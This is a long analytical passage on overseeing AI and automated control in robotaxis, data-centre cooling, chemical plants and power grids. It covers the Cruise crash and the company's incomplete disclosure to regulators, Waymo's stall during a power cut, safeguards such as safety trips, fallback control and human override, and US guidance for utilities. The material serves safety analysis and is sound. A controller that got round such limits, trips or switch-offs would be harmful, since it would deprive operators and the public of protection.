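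Elish's argument explains who was punished better than it explains what caused the crash. Vasquez could have prevented it, so she had more control than Elish's general description implies. But Uber could also have prevented it by leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on, keeping a second employee in the car or watching its own recordings. Elish limits her claim to perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not expect every automated system to produce such scapegoats.

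### San Francisco, 2023: a car that stopped and then moved

By 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Contractors in Arizona could help a car remotely but did not watch each one continuously. On the night of 2 October, a woman crossed against the signal and had to stop in the road because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

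| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, and the Cruise car goes on accelerating towards it |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, with the woman underneath |
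| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The system registers a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It had tracked her while she crossed and had a camera image of the Nissan hitting her, but its software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. It then lost track of her as a pedestrian. When it finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the road.

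The woman was severely injured, and what happened after the car first stopped made matters worse. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stop in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, the equivalent of a factory robot's safe state. This is often a good response, because a car with a damaged sensor or a scraped door is safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, where another vehicle may hit it or it may block an ambulance.

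Pulling over was the wrong safety response with a person under the car. The collision software had classified the frontal impact as a side impact, partly because the lidar (a laser sensor) could not see the area beside the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb and therefore had little reason to move. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise what they meant. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres if the slipping wheel had not cut it short.

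The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. The mistake was in the rule that matched a type of collision to a type of stop. The investigators also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from the remote staff before moving. The car waited a twentieth of a second, which gave them no chance to respond. When they connected, it was already pulling over, and one of them had seen the woman on the bonnet in a short video of the crash. A car that waits for approval might block an ambulance or a tram. But after a suspected collision with a person, blocking the road for a minute is usually much less dangerous than moving a car that may have someone beneath it.

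### What Cruise told the regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run driverless cars in the state, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, deals with defects and recalls. All three agencies depended on Cruise for the data from the car.

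Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had disclosed, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. Before Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it in those meetings. The staff intended to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and to let the officials ask questions, but poor internet connections prevented or may have prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. Cruise also gave journalists a video that ended before its car hit her, and did not correct that account after learning more.

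The DMV maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video and found no evidence of an intention to mislead, but it could not establish from the computer records which video the DMV had seen. The firm interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were the companies under scrutiny. Commenting on the report's release, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that it has nothing on GM's internal discussions.

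Cruise's defence is weak even if its account is accurate. Its executives focused on showing, correctly, that the Nissan had caused the first collision. But a regulator also had to decide whether the other Cruise cars were safe, and the car's movement after the crash was the most important fact for that decision. A company that knows about such a movement should describe it rather than rely on a video to show it.

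### Suspension, recall and fines

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operation in the rest of the country. In the 22 days between the accident and the suspension, Cruise's cars kept carrying people through the city with software that could repeat the same manoeuvre.

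On 7 November, Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA for 950 cars because they could try to pull over after a collision when they should stay put. Cruise owned the cars, so it could update their software without having to persuade customers to bring them in.

The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations by January 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. All these penalties were for Cruise's reporting rather than its car's driving, and they were small compared with the cost of losing the permits. Cruise replaced many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business.

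California's power to suspend was therefore far more effective than the fines, and Arizona had no comparable permit to withdraw in 2018. But a suspension works only if the regulator finds out what happened. It also takes all of a company's driverless cars off the road, so an agency may hesitate to use it over a fault that has not yet injured anyone.

### The December 2025 power cut

In the third event, on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet owns, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion, but there was no serious collision.

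Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many asked for confirmation at about the same time, and some had to wait in the junction for an answer.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the newest request will wait five minutes. A stationary car can also block others, which may then send requests too.

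Stopping to ask is a sensible safe state when one car is unsure about a junction, but it works poorly when hundreds of cars become unsure for the same reason. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. It said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This would shorten the queue but also remove the human check on some crossings.

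Waymo suspended the service that evening, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in stages. It resumed the next day. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road. He had to ask because the city did not license them. Police could direct traffic around a stalled car or have it towed, and the DMV could have suspended Waymo's permit, as it had Cruise's. But suspending the permit would not have cleared the junctions, and officials needed Waymo's staff and software to drive stalled cars out of them.

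### California's rules for clearing a fleet

A state law passed in 2024, a year before the power cut, addresses part of this problem. Its main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, and the DMV has written more detailed regulations to go with them.

| Subject | What California requires |
|---|---|
| Orders to clear an area | Emergency officials can send an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes |
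| Calls from emergency services | The company must answer within 30 seconds |
| Traffic violations | Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV, normally within 72 hours |
| Contact at the scene | Each car needs a voice link to remote staff, and emergency crews need a way to take control of it |
| Remote staff | The company must ensure that they meet standards of training and qualification |

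Before these notices, police could not write an ordinary ticket for a moving violation by a driverless car because there was no driver to receive it. A notice gives the DMV a record of what officers saw, independent of the company's account, though it is not itself a fine. The regulations also let the DMV limit a fleet's size or where and when it operates, so the department has options short of the complete suspension it imposed on Cruise.

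San Francisco officials would have had more than a phone call to rely on in December 2025 if they could have ordered an area cleared. However, the two-minute limit covers only directing the cars, and emptying the streets could take longer because a car that is waiting for remote help or stuck behind another car may not be able to leave. If officials mark a large area during a power cut, the same remote staff may have to deal with the order, the cars' questions and calls from fire crews all at once. The 30-second limit is therefore hardest to meet in the emergencies where it matters most, and the DMV would need to see how companies perform in a simulated citywide emergency as well as on an ordinary day.

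An electronic order to clear an area also depends on the company's own systems. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on fast elevated roads with passengers inside. Police reported no injuries and gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. The fault was apparently on the operator's side, whereas the Waymo cars had stalled because of an event in the city. If such a fault also cuts the link between a company and its cars, the cars can't receive the order. Someone then has to go to each car and move it by hand or tow it away, which takes far longer than two minutes for a hundred cars.

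## Learning controllers in data centres and chemical plants: the operator sets the limits

The company that runs a data centre or chemical plant sets the limits within which the AI may act. Switching off the AI need not stop the equipment, because operators can return the pumps and valves to conventional control. A separate protective system can shut the process down even if the AI is still sending commands.

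### Google's cooling control in 2018

Servers give off heat all the time, so a data centre can't simply turn its cooling off. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 the AI was changing the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

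1. Software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded combinations that would break the operators' limits or whose effects it could not predict with confidence. From the rest, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the command against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

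The on-site check matters most if the cloud software is faulty, because the local system can still reject a bad command. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the system left it automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. Conventional rules then took over gradually, so that the equipment did not jump to new settings.

Google's measurements showed that the AI reduced the energy needed per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months, compared with the period before AI control. Google had kept the AI within a narrow range of settings and expected to widen the range later. Each wider range would need its own tests, because good results inside the old range show little about conditions outside it.

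### Limits on commands and limits on results

DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane later tried a similar controller where demand for cooling is less steady, on a university campus and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains how the controller worked. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward. Here, the reward was for low energy use.

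Every five minutes the controller took in 50 measurements and compared about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. The building managers had given it 59 limits on its commands, such as the permitted range for a temperature setting, and software can enforce these exactly. Another 24 limits applied to results, such as the water temperature some time later. The controller could respect those only as far as its predictions were right, so it added a margin and kept a combination only if

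μ + α × σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average forecast of several neural networks, σ is how widely their forecasts differ, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay at or below 9°C and α is 1. If the networks forecast 8.6°C on average with a spread of 0.3°C, μ + ασ is 8.9°C and the combination passes. With a spread of 0.5°C, the total is 9.1°C and the controller rejects the combination. This margin does not help when all the networks make the same mistake. If no combination passed, control returned to the building's existing rules.

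The limits were hard to write because the managers, who could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, had never had to define every unacceptable one in advance. Some limits conflicted so that no command was allowed, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. In one of the trials, the AI kept within the limits on results most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller. That is tolerable if a breach only makes a shop too warm, but not if it ruptures a vessel.

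Testing also exposed a fault that an ordinary accuracy score would have missed. Because the old controller had nearly always used the same settings, a model could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, but such a model is useless for choosing settings. Luo and colleagues therefore changed one setting at a time, for example a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the model's prediction with what engineers expected.

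In each three-month trial, the AI and the conventional controller alternated, usually day by day. Adjusted for weather and load, energy use under the AI was 9% lower on the campus and 13% lower in the complex. Alternating also kept the conventional controller, which was the fallback, in regular use, as few permanent installations would.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source. The paper by Luo and colleagues comes close to being such a source, since it describes its core algorithm as similar to the one that controlled cooling there. It is unclear whether either controller is still running in 2026. There is better evidence of long-term use at a Japanese chemical plant.

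### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

The plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and is now owned by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had failed at this, partly because rain or snow could upset the balance.

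Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, supplied a reinforcement-learning controller for an ENEOS chemical plant. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked what it would have done in past operating conditions, including when problems had occurred, and veteran operators judged the instructions it produced from live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, adds that operators spent six months reviewing the controller's recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted.

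Yokogawa built and maintained the AI. JSR, which deployed it, supplied the plant data, set the task, assessed safety and helped connect the AI to the existing control system. JSR therefore had a larger part in the testing than a factory usually has when it buys a finished robot.

The AI controlled the two valves directly for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in service. Operators could switch the AI off, but nobody took over during the trial. All the product met its specification.

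The absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems, because operators may be unsure whether they are allowed to stop the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators who saw the AI moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and asked whether they could stop it. An operator who has to ask may hesitate in an emergency, so a plant should agree beforehand that anyone on shift may switch the AI off without permission.

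The companies made the controller permanent in March 2023, after almost a year of operation in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure does not cover the whole plant's steam consumption.

By 2026 the column had run under AI control for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to an ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global. The software changed during that time. Yokogawa stressed in its 2023 announcement that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but it later described a new version that started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers preferred a better one.

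### From two valves to a standard product

Aramco, the Saudi oil company, uses Yokogawa's controllers for a larger task at its Fadhili gas plant. Several AI agents together run the unit that removes acid gases, such as poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with chemicals called amines. The companies trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervened much less often. These were early results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

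In November 2026 Yokogawa made the technique a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that the learned controller runs on the same on-site computer as the ordinary control loops. Operators see it on their usual screens, much like any other loop.

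This removes the need for a link to a distant cloud, but it also means that a fault in one computer could disable both the AI and the conventional control meant to replace it, unless the plant has a backup. The familiar display makes the controller easier to supervise, but operators may forget that it can behave differently from an ordinary control loop. A customer that buys a standard function may also be less willing to spend the 18 months that JSR and Yokogawa spent on preparation and trials.

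### The trip that shuts the process down

Chemical plants usually have a safety instrumented system, which, like the laser scanner beside a robot arm, works whatever the controller does. Its sensors, logic and valves bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. On a distillation column, for example, a sensor that detects a high liquid level could signal a dedicated safety computer, which would then close the steam valve even if the AI has set it to open. Engineers call this action a trip.

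A worker may set off the scanner three times an hour, but a trip may not act for years, and its valve can stick unnoticed in that time. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that some failures shut the process down needlessly, while dangerous ones stay hidden unless automatic diagnostics reveal them. The company that runs the plant has to find the hidden failures through proof tests, for instance by simulating a high level and checking that the valve closes.

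IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, sets no single interval for the tests. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the frequency has to follow from the calculated average probability that the trip fails when needed. For a simple trip with one chain of parts, this is approximately

P = λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. If such a failure occurs once in 100 years on average and the plant tests the trip every year, the probability that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to 1% just before the next. The average is 0.5%, or 5 failures in 1,000 demands. Testing every two years doubles it.

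A British site with major chemical hazards has to show the regulator how it chose its test frequency. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, it is also expected to justify any departure from the standards. The site does the testing, but these explanations give the regulator something specific to inspect.

A full test often interrupts production, as Risknowlogy points out, so the plant has a financial reason to postpone it. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* warns against relying on proof tests alone and asks whether changes to the plant have affected the protection the plant needs. Replacing a human operator with a learned controller is one such change.

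### Why the same trip can leave a higher risk

The trip matters only when the process leaves its normal range and heads towards an accident. Engineers call this an excursion. If excursions and trip failures are independent, the accident rate is the number of excursions a year multiplied by the probability that the trip fails:

accidents per year = excursions per year × P

Suppose a dangerous excursion occurs once in ten years under manual control, and the trip fails 5 times in 1,000 demands. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. If a new controller causes one excursion a year, the rate rises to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years. The table adds three variations.

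| Situation | Excursions | Trip failures per 1,000 demands | One accident expected in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 in 10 years | 5 | 2,000 years |
| Controller that causes more excursions | 1 a year | 5 | 200 years |
| The same, with proof tests every two years | 1 a year | 10 | 100 years |
| The same, with a trip ten times as reliable | 1 a year | 0.5 | 2,000 years |
| Controller that causes fewer excursions | 1 in 20 years | 5 | 4,000 years |

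Over a plant's 30-year life, the chance of at least one accident is about 1.5% at a rate of one in 2,000 years and 14% at one in 200 years. The trip itself is unchanged and would still pass every proof test. It still stops 995 excursions in 1,000, but there are now ten times as many excursions. A vendor can therefore correctly say that a plant's safety system is unchanged even though the plant has become more dangerous.

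The plant could restore the old level by testing the trip about every five weeks instead of every year, assuming the tests find every fault. It could also add an independent safeguard that fails no more than once in ten demands. The company should subtract the cost of either measure from the energy savings.

The sum also assumes that the trip can cope with whatever the new controller does. Suppose the trip acts when a vessel is 90% full. If the level is rising by one percentage point a minute, the vessel overflows ten minutes later. If it is rising by five points a minute, the vessel overflows in two minutes, and a valve that needs three minutes to take effect will be too late even if it works as tested. This matters at a plant like Yokkaichi, where staff say the AI can move two valves at once, which a person can't do. Fixed limits on how fast the valves may move would help, and engineers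 should recalculate the available time before they connect the AI.

Multiplying the probability of an excursion by the probability that the trip fails also gives far too low a figure when the controller and the trip rely on the same level sensor. If it reads too low, the controller may overfill the vessel and the trip will not react, so one fault causes both the excursion and the trip's failure.

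### What a shutdown costs

Even when a trip works, the plant has to restart afterwards, and accidents can happen during the restart. In the example with one excursion a year, the plant has almost one emergency shutdown and restart a year, instead of one in ten years. The calculation above does not include accidents during those restarts.

Restarts are known to be dangerous. A digest by CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry body's finding that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also reports that most incidents happen during startup, although startup takes up little of a plant's life. The two claims conflict if "five times" is an hourly rate, because plants would have to spend at least a sixth of their time starting up for most incidents to happen then. AIChE's *Be Smart*, restart guidance from the American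 chemical engineers' institute, repeats both claims.

The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but serious accidents do happen during startup. CSB (2005) found that three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 occurred while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. During startup, staff have to steady flows, levels, temperatures and pressures all at once, while controlling many automatic systems by hand. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists other hazards: vague instructions, valves left in the wrong position, pressure to resume production, and operators tired from long hours during the shutdown.

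These hazards are a reason not to shut down a process merely because its AI behaves oddly. If the column's level is normal but the AI keeps moving valves strangely, operators can avoid a restart by switching to conventional control. If the level is already close to the trip point, they may have no time to regain control, and the trip should shut the process down. Nobody should raise the trip's limit to avoid losing production.

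The hazards of restarting a plant also limit how far more frequent testing can make up for a worse controller. If a full proof test requires a shutdown, testing every five weeks means about ten restarts a year. Engineers can test the sensor and logic separately while the plant runs, but they can't confirm that the valve will close without closing it.

### Operators who no longer move the valves

Switching off the AI is a safe choice only if something else can do its job.

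| Site | What takes over from the AI |
|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2018 | Conventional rules in the local control system |
| Campus and commercial complex | The building's existing automatic rules |
| Column at Yokkaichi | Operators, who set the two valves by hand |

Staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the AI, normal operation meant controlling these valves by hand, because conventional automation could not manage them. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, the plant's operators have missed about 140,000 chances to practise during four years of AI control. Anyone hired since 2022 may never have run the column by hand for a full shift.

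Losing manual practice would matter most during a restart, when manual work is common. AIChE observes that continuous plants may start up so rarely that their staff have little experience of the steps. AI control could therefore take away everyday practice from people who already have little practice at starting up. The safety driver in Tempe had about a second to take over from a system that rarely failed. A column operator may have several minutes, but has to choose the right valve settings, not just brake.

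Lost skill can also weaken a plant's protection against a major accident, because some plants count an operator's response to an alarm as part of that protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires more administration and documentation for these alarms than for ordinary ones. If a plant's risk assessment assumes that an operator will correct the level within ten minutes, somebody has to check that the current operators can still do so.

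Practising manual control would use up only a small part of the steam that AI control saves. Suppose operators run the column by hand for one 12-hour shift a month, or 1.6% of the time. If AI control uses 40% less steam than manual control, manual control uses 67% more than AI control, so the monthly shift would raise total steam use by about 1.1%. With four crews taking turns, each would practise three times a year. Crews could also use a simulator, possibly the one used to train the AI, to practise handling faults too dangerous to create on the real column.

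### The vendors' reply

Yokogawa argues that the AI makes the plant safer, because people also cause excursions. A tired operator who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes through the night will sometimes choose a wrong setting, and the AI doesn't tire. In its 2022 announcement, Yokogawa said it expected fewer errors once experienced staff no longer had to do this work around the clock. ENEOS also points out that experienced operators are retiring, so the alternative to the AI may be a less skilled person. It adds that its staff learn new techniques by watching how the AI adjusts the valves. The ENEOS manager in Control Global's article accepts that the AI must never be "the only safety barrier".

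Four years of operation support part of this argument. If no dangerous excursion occurred, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.75 excursions a year. A controller that caused one a year would have only a 2% chance of going four years without one, so the pessimistic case in the table looks unlikely for this column. But four years is too short to show that the AI is as good as the manual control in the example, which would take 30 years without an excursion, or three years on ten similar columns with the same controller. The phrase "no model-related problems" may also leave out excursions that the companies blamed on something else.

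The other evidence is less direct. Steam savings and good product quality suggest a steady process, but a controller can also save energy by running the process closer to a limit. Fewer interventions at Fadhili could mean the process needs less correction, or that operators have become more willing to leave it alone. The evidence also comes from the vendor and its customers, who chose suitable processes and prepared them with unusual care.

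Plant control systems already log alarms and trips, and these records could settle much of this. ENEOS and Aramco could publish how many of each occurred per 1,000 hours before and after the AI took over, with the model version and any change to the alarm limits. Trips may be so rare that a useful comparison would take decades, but if high-level alarms came once a week under manual control, a year of operation with the AI would show whether they had become much more or less frequent.

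## American guidance for utilities: duties assigned on paper, mostly without force

US government agencies have set out who should test, monitor and stop AI in power grids, waterworks and similar infrastructure, but utilities and their suppliers can ignore most of this advice without penalty. The two main documents are a 2024 framework from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and 2025 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The high-voltage power grid also has compulsory reliability rules, so it is a useful case for seeing what the advice adds to binding rules.

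### What Homeland Security asked of each party

DHS released its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. It covers 16 sectors, including energy and communications, and three sources of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how companies design or install AI. An example of the third is a model that recommends a dangerous valve setting when no attacker is involved.

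The framework divides voluntary duties among five groups. The table draws on summaries by two law firms, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025), and, for the government's role, on Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Check the hardware and software they buy, look for vulnerabilities, keep backups for critical services, and give customers a way to report suspicious activity |
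| AI developers | Test models in normal and unusual conditions, look for dangerous capabilities, support independent assessment of riskier models, and let customers assess the risks themselves |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions, maintain cybersecurity, and tell the public how they use AI |
| Government | Use law and regulation to advance AI standards, clarify how companies report incidents, and fund responsible uses |
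| Civil society, such as unions and universities | Help to write practical standards and inform the public |

Developers do much of the testing, while operators decide how to use the results. This division is reasonable because a waterworks can't examine a large model the way its developer can, and the developer doesn't know how a stopped pump would affect the town. But a voluntary framework can't compel a developer to share its test results or give anyone the power to order an unsafe system shut off.

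### Whether the framework still has official standing

DHS wrote the framework with its AI Safety and Security Board, which it had set up that spring to advise the secretary (DHS, 2024). The board included the heads of technology and infrastructure companies. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, said at the launch that all 23 members supported the practices and that he expected them to put the framework into effect. He predicted that the framework "will endure" and hoped the next administration would keep the board.

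The board lasted less than a year. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees the same month. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board, effective 7 March.

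DHS doesn't appear to have withdrawn the framework, but probably nobody maintains it. CISA, which is part of DHS, still listed it on its *Partner AI Publications* web page in October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure* records its status as "adopted". However, CISA left it out of the list of resources in its own guidance in December 2025.

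A replacement may come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose general framework for managing AI risks is also voluntary. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) proposes a version for infrastructure, including industrial control systems. It is a concept note, so it doesn't yet give utilities anything to follow.

### The 2025 guidance for computers that run physical plant

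Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers and dam gates. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document sets out four principles and is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents.

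The first is to understand AI, including how a model can become less accurate as the plant changes. Staff should learn to check the model's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own eyes and ears.

The second is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all. The agencies advise looking first at any established technology that does the job. There are financial as well as safety reasons for caution. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory, cites data that 95% of organisations see little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

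The third principle concerns governance and testing. The utility should agree on roles with the AI's developer, the equipment supplier and any integrator, so that it's clear who is responsible after an accident. It should try the AI on test equipment, then on a realistic system with real hardware that isn't serving customers, and only then in the live plant.

The fourth principle is to build in oversight and ways to fail safely. CISA and its partners recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and logging their inputs and outputs. They also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the log, so investigators can tell its actions from those of an operator or an ordinary program.

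They also tell utilities to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a model checks a grid every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, for a condition that occurs 20 times a year. If it catches 95% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks, it produces 19 correct alarms and about 105 false ones. Roughly five in six alarms would be false, so operators might dismiss a correct one.

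### Human decisions, manual operation and language models

The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person taking part in the decision (a "human in the loop"). If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. An AI that acts directly needs more caution, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The agencies suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, for example when a reading passes a threshold or a second sensor's reading conflicts with the AI's output.

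Utilities may still use autonomous control, and they decide where to put those points. The points also need to leave the operator enough time. An operator who must approve a command within three seconds is in much the same position as the safety driver in Tempe.

The agencies say that any process using AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Utilities should set the thresholds for this in advance, include possible AI failures in their emergency plans, and work out how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, as could happen at the Yokkaichi column. But they don't say how often staff should practise or how quickly they should be able to take over, so a utility could follow the advice in its written plans without ever having tried a handover.

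In unusually firm advice, the agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This is partly because these models can invent plausible but false information, and developers usually build some randomness into their answers. The agencies expect utilities to use language models mostly in business systems, and to use simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

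The rule is harder to apply when a language model only informs a decision. If it summarises 200 alarms for an operator and leaves out the important one, the operator still makes the decision, but based on a misleading summary. A cautious utility would keep the original alarms on the screen and treat the summary as an extra.

### What to demand of vendors

Some control equipment now comes with AI built in. The agencies tell utilities to negotiate contracts in which the vendor explains what the AI does, lists the software inside the product and discloses where the models run. The vendor should also warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The utility should be able to restrict the use of its data, run the product without a constant internet connection, and decide when to disable AI features.

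The right to disable the AI is the most useful of these, because it lets the operator stop relying on a doubtful model without waiting for the vendor to repair it. The demands on testing are weaker. The guidance says utilities should learn how the vendor tested its product, but it doesn't tell them to insist on access to the model or on any minimum test result.

As with forklift manufacturers, a small waterworks is less likely to get such terms than a large power company. The companies named as contributors to the guidance were BP and five suppliers of networking or security products: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi and Palo Alto Networks. None is a leading developer of general AI models, although the promised warnings may depend on what such a developer tells the vendor.

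### An AI that recommends opening a power line

Grid operators are already interested in AI that helps with urgent decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that could give its staff real-time recommendations. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding similar tools.

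In a hypothetical example, three parallel lines carry 1,000 megawatts between two regions. The electricity divides according to the lines' electrical resistance, so line A carries 500 megawatts and lines B and C carry 250 each. Line A can carry 450 megawatts continuously or 600 for a short time, while B and C can each carry 600. Line A is therefore overloaded, and the AI recommends opening its circuit breakers to shift its power to B and C.

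| Situation | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 500 MW, overloaded | 250 MW | 250 MW |
| Line A opened | 0 | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Line A opened, then line B fails | 0 | 0 | 1,000 MW, badly overloaded |
| Transfer reduced to 900 MW instead | 450 MW | 225 MW | 225 MW |
| Transfer reduced, then line B fails | 600 MW, for a short time | 0 | 300 MW |

The switching that the AI recommends removes the overload but leaves the grid unable to survive losing another line. Asking power stations to change their output so that the lines carry only 900 megawatts solves both problems. Grid companies already use conventional simulation software to check which further failures would be dangerous. If the control system runs every AI recommendation through this software first, it can reject the switching without knowing how the model arrived at it.

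### Who tests, watches and overrides the switching

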